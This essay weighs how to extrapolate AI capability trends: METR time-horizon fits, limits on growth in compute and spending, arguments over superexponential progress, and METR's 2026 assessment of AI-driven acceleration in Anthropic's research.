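Growth can be exponential on average for as long as new factors of that kind keep arriving. Suppose a new innovation arrives every two years, and each one eventually multiplies the time horizon by ten. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so the average doubling time is 24/3.3 months, or about 7 months, even though the gains from each innovation run out. Extending METR's trend then means predicting that innovations of about the same size will keep arriving about as often.

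Airspeed records illustrate both halves of this argument. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes three or four generations of aircraft technology, including propellers and turbojets, each of which improved until a better one replaced it. The last reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h. Nobody had enough economic or regulatory reason to develop a successor, and the record still stands.

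### How much the choice of curve matters

METR rejected logistic fits because it had seen no slowdown and because the fitted ceiling would be unreliable. But a logistic curve at a tenth of its ceiling also shows almost no slowdown. METR found that an exponential fitted its data much better than linear or hyperbolic curves, but neither of those has a ceiling. Epoch AI tested eight curves in April 2026, none of them logistic.

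splained complains that people treat the difference as a technicality. Ethan Mollick had written in one post that his "exponential" improvement was technically logistic, and splained replied that this was no minor concession, because one curve keeps rising and the other stops.

That is true of long forecasts but not of short ones, because the two curves begin alike.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows how far forecasts from the same test results can diverge. It fits four curves, including an S-curve, to METR's record of passes and failures and finds that they describe the past about equally well. On average, the exponential reaches a 50% horizon of one month in September 2028, and a faster-than-exponential curve reaches it in November 2027. The S-curve almost never reaches it. A METR researcher objected in the comments that the alternatives would probably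 fit badly on data going back to 2019. The post's author added the older data and found that the curves still fit nearly equally well.

When the data don't show whether a curve is levelling off, a forecaster needs a default. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process nobody understands will last about as long again as it already has. Under this rule, if a trend is *a* years old, the chance that it lasts at least *s* more years is *a*/(*a* + *s*). The essay dates the AI trend from 2019, making it seven years old, which gives a 22% chance that it ends within two years.

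The estimate from Lindy's law depends on when the trend began. If growth since late 2024 comes mainly from reasoning, as Ge and colleagues believe, the relevant trend is about two years old, and the chance that it ends within the next two years is 50% under Lindy's law. The law is therefore a reasonable answer to someone who is sure the slowdown starts now, but it isn't strong evidence that growth will continue.

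### Recognizing a real slowdown

A single disappointing model says little. A better sign is a run of new frontier models that all fall below the earlier trend line, by a growing percentage. splained used this kind of check on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, where the latest eight models were all below Mollick's exponential curve. If each model were equally likely to be above or below the line, the chance of eight in a row below it would be 1 in 256. (Models tested on the same tasks share some of their errors, so the real chance is higher.)

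The next step is to rule out the test itself as the cause of the flattening. GPQA scores had to flatten as they neared 100%. METR's chart stopped in May 2026 when it reached the limit of its tasks, and a forecaster who took that for a plateau would have been proved wrong by November.

The choice of tasks can also make a trend bend, even if the tasks have no ceiling. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty is almost flat across tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. If AI improves steadily, its time horizon should pass through that range quickly and then appear to slow down. A bend just above 30 minutes, where the frontier was in early 2025, would therefore be weak evidence about AI progress in general.

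If growth is logistic, the gap below the exponential widens fairly quickly once it becomes visible. It grows from 10% to 50% in about 3.2 doublings at the original pace, which is about 14 months at 131 days per doubling and less than a year at the 3.6 months reported in November 2026. A forecaster who checks the trend every few months should therefore notice the slowdown around the turning point, but probably not much before it.

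## Asking what keeps a trend going

A forecaster who knows what drives a trend could anticipate a slowdown before it shows on the chart. AI models have improved because companies have spent more on training them, chips have become faster and researchers have found better algorithms. Any of these could slow before test scores do. But forecasters disagree about whether studying a trend's causes improves forecasts.

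### Trusting a trend without explaining it

Critics of extrapolation argue that past data can't show whether the causes behind a trend will persist. For example, a driver may have moved steadily forward for 100 meters, but that record doesn't show that there is a wall 10 meters ahead. The physicist David Deutsch has compared extrapolating a trend without a good account of its cause to saying that a wizard did it.

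This argument is strongest when several different causes would have produced the same data. AI companies' revenue might have grown so fast because of an investment bubble, because AI is useful for a limited range of work, or because transformative AI is near. Each explanation would fit the curve so far, but would lead to very different growth from here.

Defenders of extrapolation reply that people can name only some of the causes of a trend. A forecaster who finds a limit to each known driver leaves out the drivers that nobody has invented yet and the incentives that push people to look for substitutes, and so tends to predict a slowdown too early. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the examples of UN demographers, who kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters, who kept predicting the same for growth in solar installations. Both trends continued for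 years.

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay written before reasoning models existed, argued that AI would soon run into limits of compute, algorithms and data. Its main evidence on compute was that Moore's law was slowing down. It was right about the slowdown, but training compute kept growing exponentially because companies bought far more chips.

A few hand-picked cases don't show how often trends continue despite arguments that they will slow. But they suggest that an obstacle is good evidence of a coming slowdown only if there is also reason to think nobody will find a way around it.

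### What kept Moore's law going

In 1965, Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, noted that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that Moore's chart had only four real data points: 8, 16, 32 and 64 components, for 1962 to 1965. Moore extended the line by ten years, to about 65,000 components, and later called this "a wild extrapolation". In 1975 he changed his forecast to a doubling every two years, and chipmakers kept roughly to that pace for more than three decades. Chip designers report slower progress since about 2010, though industry leaders disagree about whether Moore's law is dead.

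A related trend, Dennard scaling, stopped sooner. In 1974, Robert Dennard of IBM explained that smaller transistors need less voltage and current, so a chip of a given area uses about the same power however many transistors it holds. This let chipmakers raise clock speeds with each generation without overheating the chip, until clock speeds stopped rising in 2007. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) gives two physical reasons why the scaling ended: engineers struggled to reduce the voltage below 1 volt, and an insulating layer in each transistor leaked current once it was less than 7 atoms thick.

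Transistor counts kept growing because chipmakers changed the insulating material and put several processors on each chip, but more transistors no longer meant proportionally faster processors. In 1975, the Intel executive David House had predicted that chip performance would double every 18 months without using more power. His forecast depended on both growing transistor counts and Dennard scaling, so it failed when Dennard scaling broke down.

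Moore's law also took more and more work to maintain. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues found that doubling chip density in 2014 took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing the research spending of the main semiconductor firms by the wages of highly skilled workers. The increase from 1971 to 2014 was between 8-fold and 26-fold, depending on which spending they counted. Since chip density grew at a roughly constant rate, the average researcher's contribution to that growth must have fallen by the same factor.

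Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that this is no surprise. The 26th doubling takes a chip from 32 million to 64 million times its original density, and it argues there is no reason to expect that to be as easy as the first. This is a fair objection to calling the later ideas "harder", but the lesson for forecasters is still that a straight line on a logarithmic chart can depend on an input that has to keep growing.

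The chip industry could keep increasing its research effort for decades because an 18-fold increase over 43 years means doubling only about once every ten years. AI companies are increasing their inputs much faster. At the current growth rate, the cost of training a leading model rises 18-fold in about 2.3 years.

### How fast the inputs to AI are growing

The table gives recent growth rates for the main inputs. Most come from Epoch AI.

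| Input | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Spending on training a model | 3.5× | 6.6 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 3–4× | 6–8 months |
| Training data needed to match compute | about 2.2× | 10 months |

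Training compute is roughly the money spent multiplied by the computing that each dollar buys. Multiplying the growth in spending (3.5-fold) by the growth in computing per dollar (1.49-fold) gives 5.2, close to the measured fivefold growth in compute (Epoch AI gives a range of 4 to 6). Measured in doublings, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth and better chips for one quarter. The compute trend therefore depends mostly on companies' ability and willingness to keep paying more.

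*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months. Each year companies used 1.6 times as many chips, and each chip was 1.6 times as powerful. Hardware costs and power needs roughly doubled every year.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a model needs to reach the same performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute required halves about every 8 months, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei guessed a fourfold gain per year, and Gundlach and colleagues found a threefold gain. These are close, but *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* argues for a far higher rate when developers are matching a level another model has already reached. The rate of algorithmic progress is thus much less certain than the growth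 rate of compute.

The figure for data is a requirement rather than a measurement. DeepMind showed in 2022 that extra compute is of little use without extra data, and that the best amount of data grows roughly with the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, data should grow by a factor of about 2.2. People don't write new text nearly that fast. So far researchers have got around this by generating data in new ways, such as letting models learn from their own attempts at problems, but nobody knows how long that will work.

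### How long the inputs can keep growing

The nine-month doubling time for chip sales since 2024 comes from an October 2026 estimate by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In 2023, the computing power sold per quarter grew about sixfold a year, doubling in less than five months. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and might only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

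The compute used to train leading models is growing faster than the supply of chips, so the top developers must be taking a larger share of that supply or training for longer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they had 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. If the world total instead grew 2.6-fold each year, the rate Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives for a recent year, their share would double in about 1.6 years.

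Once the top companies run out of spare capacity to buy, they can grow only as fast as total supply. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth would then require spending on AI chips and data centers to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even exact doubling would bring that spending to $128 trillion in 2034, more than the world's current annual output. Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop when growth slows, since chips will keep improving and companies can train new models with a fixed amount of compute.

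Money doesn't seem to be the limit yet. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But its *AI data centers* reported in June that capital spending by five large technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations before the end of the year.

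The largest data centers take about two years to build. Much of the capacity for 2027 and 2028 must therefore already be under construction, which makes compute easier to forecast for those years than for later ones.

### Forecasting capability from compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned this kind of reasoning into dates. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithms improve when researchers run experiments, which also take compute, and further improvements may get harder to find. A fixed budget for experiments would then bring smaller and smaller proportional gains, just as a fixed number of researchers would have in the chip industry. Steady algorithmic progress therefore needs steadily growing compute, and the model reduces to one line:

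growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

Here c is a constant, and growth rates are in doublings per year. If compute doubles half as often, the time horizon does too, so a doubling time of seven months becomes fourteen months.

For future compute, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, as reported by The Information. In those projections, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. AI would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033, rather than in 2029 as it would if the old trend continued. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years.

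A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones because more of the doublings happen after it. If the doubling time rises from seven months to fourteen, a milestone four doublings past that point arrives 28 months late, and one eight doublings past it arrives 56 months late. Milestones reached before the slowdown aren't delayed.

These dates assume, among other things, that compute, rather than human or AI labor, limits research on algorithms. With human researchers added, halving compute growth would reduce time-horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that do the research themselves could make a much larger difference.

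Another assumption is that each doubling of compute keeps multiplying the time horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families whose members differ in compute but share the same algorithms. The factor was roughly constant over four orders of magnitude of compute, with some sign that returns fell at the top of that range. When they allowed for falling returns, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

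The assumption that c is constant already looks doubtful. In their data for OpenAI, compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, doubling about every seven months. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI's compute doubled about every six months between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. If c were constant, time horizons should have doubled at about that rate too, but METR estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months for models since 2023. Something other than compute, perhaps reasoning training, must have sped up the trend.

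By November 2026, the best models could reportedly finish tasks about a work week long. A one-month horizon is about two doublings beyond that, so at 4.3 months per doubling, AI would reach it around August 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. By the forecasting model's logic, the headline four-year delay to that milestone would disappear, though longer horizons would still be delayed.

### Extrapolating until the answer is impossible

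You can quickly show that a trend can't last forever by extending it until it passes a hard limit. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. World output is about $111 trillion a year, or 3,700 times as much. The table shows when revenue would pass today's world output at various growth rates, starting from $30 billion at the end of March 2026.

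| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Revenue passes world output |
|---|---|---|
| 80× | Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026 | early 2028 |
| 10× | Anthropic's earlier average, above $1 billion | late 2029 |
| 7× | Anthropic from July 2025, before the jump | mid-2030 |
| 3.4× | OpenAI's average, above $1 billion | end of 2032 |
| 2× | for comparison | early 2038 |

The check shows that growth must slow before these dates unless the world economy also starts growing many times faster, but it doesn't show when the slowdown will start. Revenue could level off at $100 billion, less than two doublings from $30 billion, or at $10 trillion, more than eight doublings away. These outcomes imply very different things about AI.

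Anthropic's revenue growth shows how little the check helps predict when growth will slow. Epoch AI's *Anthropic could surpass OpenAI* warned that growth rates this high often fall as companies get bigger, and noted that Anthropic's might have already started to fall, from 10-fold to 7-fold a year. But its revenue more than tripled over the first quarter of 2026.

The check also isn't evidence for transformative AI, even if Anthropic's trend leads to revenues that only transformative AI could earn. A sandwich chain with $4 billion in sales and 16% annual growth would pass today's world output in about 70 years at that rate, but nobody concludes from this that its sandwiches will transform the economy.

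### Tasks that AI can't do yet

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, argues that a causal account points to faster progress than the trend. People who ask for such an account usually expect it to show slower progress. Erdil's reasoning is that extrapolation works well for tasks AI can already do to some extent, but most of the future economic gains will come from tasks it can't do at all, and those tasks have no trend to extend.

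One of Erdil's examples is a 2024 paper in which the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu estimated that language models could affect about 20% of tasks, and that automation would be worth the cost for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Costs on those tasks would fall by about 15%. Erdil thinks the estimate is reasonable for slightly better versions of the AI of the time, but not for what AI will be able to do after ten years. In 2016, a well-known list of what AI could do didn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions.

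For tasks AI can't yet do, Erdil suggests starting from the human brain, which shows that a certain amount of computation is enough if the algorithm is good. We don't know how much computation researchers must do to find such an algorithm. Erdil puts the total so far at no more than about 10^30 calculations and sets an upper limit of 10^45 on the total needed, based on how much computation evolution could have done. If every factor of ten in that range is equally likely to be enough, a thousandfold increase by 2030 covers 3 of the 15 factors, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm. Erdil halves this to 10% because the model might be wrong, but says the true figure should be significantly higher, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

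The argument that extrapolation misses new abilities is convincing, and the record since 2016 supports it. The probability is much less reliable, because it depends on an upper limit that nobody can measure. With a limit of 10^38 instead of 10^45, the same method would give almost 40% before any adjustment.

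## Judging whether growth is speeding up

METR's doubling time is shorter for models released since 2023 than for its whole record, so growth probably sped up at some point. It may have changed once, to a faster but steady exponential, or it may be superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the last. The two possibilities look almost the same at first but lead to very different forecasts.

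### One change of pace or many

On a logarithmic chart, exponential growth that changes pace once looks like two straight lines joined at a bend, while superexponential growth keeps curving upward. Epoch AI tested both shapes in April 2026 by fitting eight curves to early results, checking how well each predicted the next six months, then adding another data point and repeating the test.

Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on three of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. On each measure, some curves that keep bending upward also predicted well, so the results favor a single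 change but don't rule out continuing acceleration.

A faster trend can also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 update, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of companies' compute spending. If a company raises reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of its training compute, the compute used for reinforcement learning grows fiftyfold on top of the general growth in compute. The company can't repeat that increase because the share can't exceed 100%.

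To see how much data it takes to tell the two shapes apart, suppose the time horizon starts at 40 hours and the first doubling takes 3.6 months. In the middle column below, every later doubling also takes 3.6 months. In the last column, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Months from start | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 127 hours | 133 hours |
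| 12 | 403 hours | 576 hours |
| 18 | 1,280 hours | 3,820 hours |
| 24 | 4,060 hours | 55,100 hours |
| 30 | 12,900 hours | 5.3 million hours |
| 35 | 33,800 hours | 690 billion hours |

After a year the columns differ by 43%, which is well within the error of a single METR estimate. After 18 months they differ by a factor of three. A forecaster therefore needs at least a year of results from several models, all measured on the same tasks, and should check whether progress was faster in the second half of that year than in the first. A company that starts releasing every small improvement can falsely appear to be progressing faster. Epoch AI guarded against this by repeating its tests with daily values.

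### Infinitely many doublings in 36 months

The last column of the table has no entry for month 36 because the formula has no finite value there. The doublings take 3.6 months, then 3.24, then 2.92, and so on. Adding them all up gives

3.6 · (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 3.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 36 months

If the first doubling takes time T and each later doubling is shorter than the one before by a fraction d, the formula reaches infinity after T/d. With a first doubling of 0.3 years, that happens after three years if d is 10% and after six years if d is 5%. No existing data set could reliably distinguish those two values of d.

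Before month 36, the formula predicts doublings too fast to be possible. The 50th would take about 15 hours and the 100th less than five minutes, but developers need time to train and test a model before it can set a record. The formula has no term for training time, the supply of chips or anything else that would slow growth. It must fail by month 36, when it reaches infinity, but it could start to fail much earlier, and we can't work out when from the formula itself.

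The curve also makes today's level of ability matter much less. Suppose the milestone is a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year. Starting from 40 hours, reaching it takes 20 months if the doubling time stays constant and 16 if it shrinks. Starting from one second, it takes 82 months with a constant doubling time but only 33 with a shrinking one. If the doubling time shrinks, then, an AI limited to one-second tasks would be less than a year and a half behind one that could finish a week's work.

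### Why long tasks might get easier

The usual argument for expecting doubling times to shrink is that long tasks need few skills beyond those needed for medium ones. Todd reports a common view that once AI has learned the planning and error correction needed for projects lasting weeks, it should be able to handle projects lasting months. If so, going from one month to two would be easier than going from one hour to two.

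A reader of Todd's essay objected that a junior programmer who can finish a multiweek feature alone is not automatically as good as a senior one at planning and guiding a million-line project over several years. This is a good objection, but it is based on human careers, and AI may acquire skills in a different order.

The best-known forecast to rely on this kind of curve is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by a team that included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland. One of the models behind it gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling took 10% less time than the last. That June, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a physicist who blogs as titotal pointed out that the curve reaches infinity within a few years almost regardless of where it starts, and that with the forecasters' own settings it matched METR's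 historical data poorly. Titotal also thought the arguments for acceleration were far too weak to justify such a specific formula.

Lifland replied for the forecasters. He accepted some of the corrections and revised the model, but defended the superexponential curve. He argued from the definition of a time horizon, which is the task length at which an AI's success rate drops to half. If an AI is at least as good as people at tasks of every length, there is no such length, so its horizon is infinite. A steady exponential never reaches infinity, so anyone who expects such an AI by a definite date must expect doubling times to shrink eventually.

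That answers the complaint that an infinite horizon is absurd, but it doesn't show that doubling times are shrinking now, or that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The forecast dates depend on both, so Titotal's criticism of the formula holds even if Lifland is right that the horizon eventually becomes infinite.

### When research speeds itself up

Another argument for acceleration is that AI helps researchers write code and run experiments, which leads to better AI, which helps them more. But researchers make the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more research than the last.

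Economists summarize the contest between the two effects in one number, r. It is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software quality here usually means algorithmic efficiency. If S is software quality and R is cumulative research effort, then

S = Rʳ

Now suppose AI does all the research, so that research proceeds at a rate proportional to S. Each doubling of software quality doubles the pace of research. But the next doubling requires more research than the last one did, by a factor of 2^(1/r). The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

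2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last and growth is superexponential. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though AI is doing all the research and getting better at it.

| r | Each doubling of software quality, compared with the last |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | takes 2.8 times as long |
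| 0.83 | takes 15% longer |
| 1 | takes equally long |
| 1.2 | takes 11% less time |
| 3.6 | takes 39% less time |

These values come from published estimates. In a 2025 analysis for the research group Forethought, Davidson and Houlden estimated r for AI software at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI had earlier estimated r at about 0.83 for the chess program Stockfish. The Forethought estimate implies almost the same shrinkage as the AI 2027 curve, but its range includes both explosive growth and rapid slowing.

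It is hard to estimate r, partly because nobody has good records of research effort. A researcher who undercounts the growth in effort will overestimate r. A more basic objection is that the number of researchers and the compute for their experiments grew together in the past, but AI can multiply the labor faster than it can multiply the chips.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has proposed an equation that shows how much this matters, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, sets out:

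software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With a fixed stock of chips, doubling the labor raises the pace of software progress by a factor of only 1.46. If r is the return when labor and chips grow together, it would have to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, for AI labor alone to keep growth accelerating.

The equation also converts claims about researcher productivity into claims about faster AI progress. The table assumes that research compute stays on its previous trend, and that software improvements and growth in training compute each account for half of AI progress.

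| Labor multiplied by | Pace of software progress | Pace of all AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.3× | 1.15× |
| 4 | 2.1× | 1.6× |
| 6.5 | 2.8× | 1.9× |
| 12 | 3.9× | 2.5× |

The first two rows show rival estimates for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, while Greenblatt thought the true gain was about 1.6-fold. Todd gives similar conversions, about 1.2 times for the 1.6-fold gain and less than 2 times for the fourfold gain. He concluded at the time that AI assistance was too weak to explain Mythos's jump in test scores.

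AI assistance with research raises the growth rate only once unless AI's contribution keeps growing. If the assistance doubles the pace of research and then stops improving, growth stays exponential but at a faster rate.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that the feedback has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. From August 12 to October 29, METR staff examined whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and whether AI was the cause. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and that METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

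METR saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

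The main public evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic's version of the ECI, where scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Points on the index correspond roughly to doublings of the time horizon, so the same speed-up would shorten a doubling time of seven months to 3.7 months.

The interval leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, so including those models could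 hide some real acceleration.

Unreleased models also affect whether growth appears to be speeding up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Without such models, thezvi writes, an observer could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed. Outsiders who track only released models may therefore notice an acceleration months late.

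METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of a rise in the pace from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7.

It is hard to check how METR reached the 80%. In informal polls on Slack, staff with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In the table above, a twelvefold gain would mean AI progress at 2.5 times the old pace, which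 is within METR's range but above its best guess.

METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. Its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as new details arrived, and it wasn't confident in the current one. Employees said AI mostly assists human researchers and makes few contributions on its own, but METR saw signs that this would soon change.

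The assessment doesn't establish superexponential growth. Its headline figure compares the slopes of two straight lines, one before October 2025 and one after, and a single change of pace would produce the same pattern. METR also mentions evidence that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, which would suggest continuing acceleration, but a few months is too short a period to tell.

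### The missing evidence

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public must therefore rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal. thezvi thinks the report implies that the removed evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its researchers were unsure how to combine it.

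Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what caused the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

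Independent access mattered because Anthropic's own public statements had been more cautious. When its index first bent upward, with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic traced the identifiable cause to advances by human researchers who had little help from AI. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR used numbers in that version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one indicator. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless given the uncertainty, but most readers of the public report would have imagined a figure well below 2.

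Later Anthropic documents came closer to METR's result. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical report published with the model) put the acceleration at 1.5 or more, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR got 1.9 mainly because it added the newer internal models. These figures cover different models, and the August report measures a different quantity, so their rise doesn't show that the acceleration is itself increasing.

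In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

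METR researchers disagree about how to measure the effect of AI. In July, Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Using standard economic models, Kwa inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. This assumes that a line of code is as valuable as it used to be, which is doubtful when AI writes most of the code and may write more than is needed. Others at METR rejected the conclusion.

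### Was Anthropic catching up?

Anthropic's growth could have risen without any change in the industry's. Todd noted in spring 2026 that the company had been behind on the ECI and might have caught up. A trailing company can copy methods that already work, so it should improve faster than the leader until it catches up. METR lists an unusually low growth rate in 2023–2025 as one reason its estimate might be too high. The drop to 1.4 when other companies are included also fits this explanation.

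Catching up can't explain all of the speedup, because even 1.4 is an acceleration. If catching up is part of the cause, Anthropic's growth should fall back toward the industry's rate once it has nobody left to copy. If its models keep improving at the faster pace while it leads, or if other leading companies speed up by a similar amount, the acceleration is real.

Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic has sped up but disputes how much of the speedup AI caused. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but companies also use compute for experiments. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. Tadepalli calculates that counting this extra compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

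In Greenblatt's equation, if labor and research compute grow by the same factor, labor contributes 55% of the gain, measured in doublings, and 55% of 80% is 44%. Extra research compute would also reduce how much more productive AI must have made the staff. In the earlier table, a pace of 1.9 required a 6.5-fold increase in labor. If research compute rose above its old path by the same factor as labor, a 2.8-fold increase in each would be enough.

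Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives. This is the weak point, because chips were scarce and the company may have bought less compute than its incentives suggest. The meaning of "due to AI" is also unclear. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made experiments more productive, AI was still the original cause.

For forecasting, it matters how much of Anthropic's speed-up came from better AI and how much came from extra research compute. Better AI can be copied to every researcher as soon as it exists, whereas research compute has to come from a limited supply of chips that are also needed for training runs and paying customers. The more of the speed-up that came from extra compute, the sooner progress is likely to settle at a faster but steady pace.

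## Setting the margin of error from past forecasts

A forecaster who has chosen a growth rate still needs to estimate how far off the forecast could be. METR's interval for its doubling time accounts for chance in which tasks the test includes, but the growth rate can also change after the forecast. The best evidence on how much growth rates tend to change comes from other technologies, whose costs people have recorded for decades.

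### Testing old trends on old data

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected 10 to 39 years of cost and production records for each of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They tested forecasting formulas by hindcasting. For each past year, they fitted each formula to the data up to that year and compared its forecasts with what happened next.

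Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas, two of which matter most here. Under a generalized Moore's law, cost falls by a constant proportion each year. Under Wright's law, proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a constant proportion each time cumulative production (the total number ever made) doubles. Wright's law forecast slightly better, but forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. A formula combining the two laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

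The two laws give similar forecasts because production usually grows exponentially too. If cost is proportional to x^(−w), where x is cumulative production, and x grows in proportion to e^(gt), then

cost ∝ e^(−wgt)

which is Moore's law with a rate of decline of wg. The laws would disagree if production suddenly grew faster or slower, but the database had too few such cases to show which would be right. In AI, training compute plays a role similar to production, so these records can't show what happens to capability when compute growth slows.

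A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one law's forecast is badly wrong, the other's is usually wrong in the same direction by a similar amount. So if extrapolating time horizons against the calendar and then against compute gives the same answer, a forecaster shouldn't treat the second forecast as independent confirmation.

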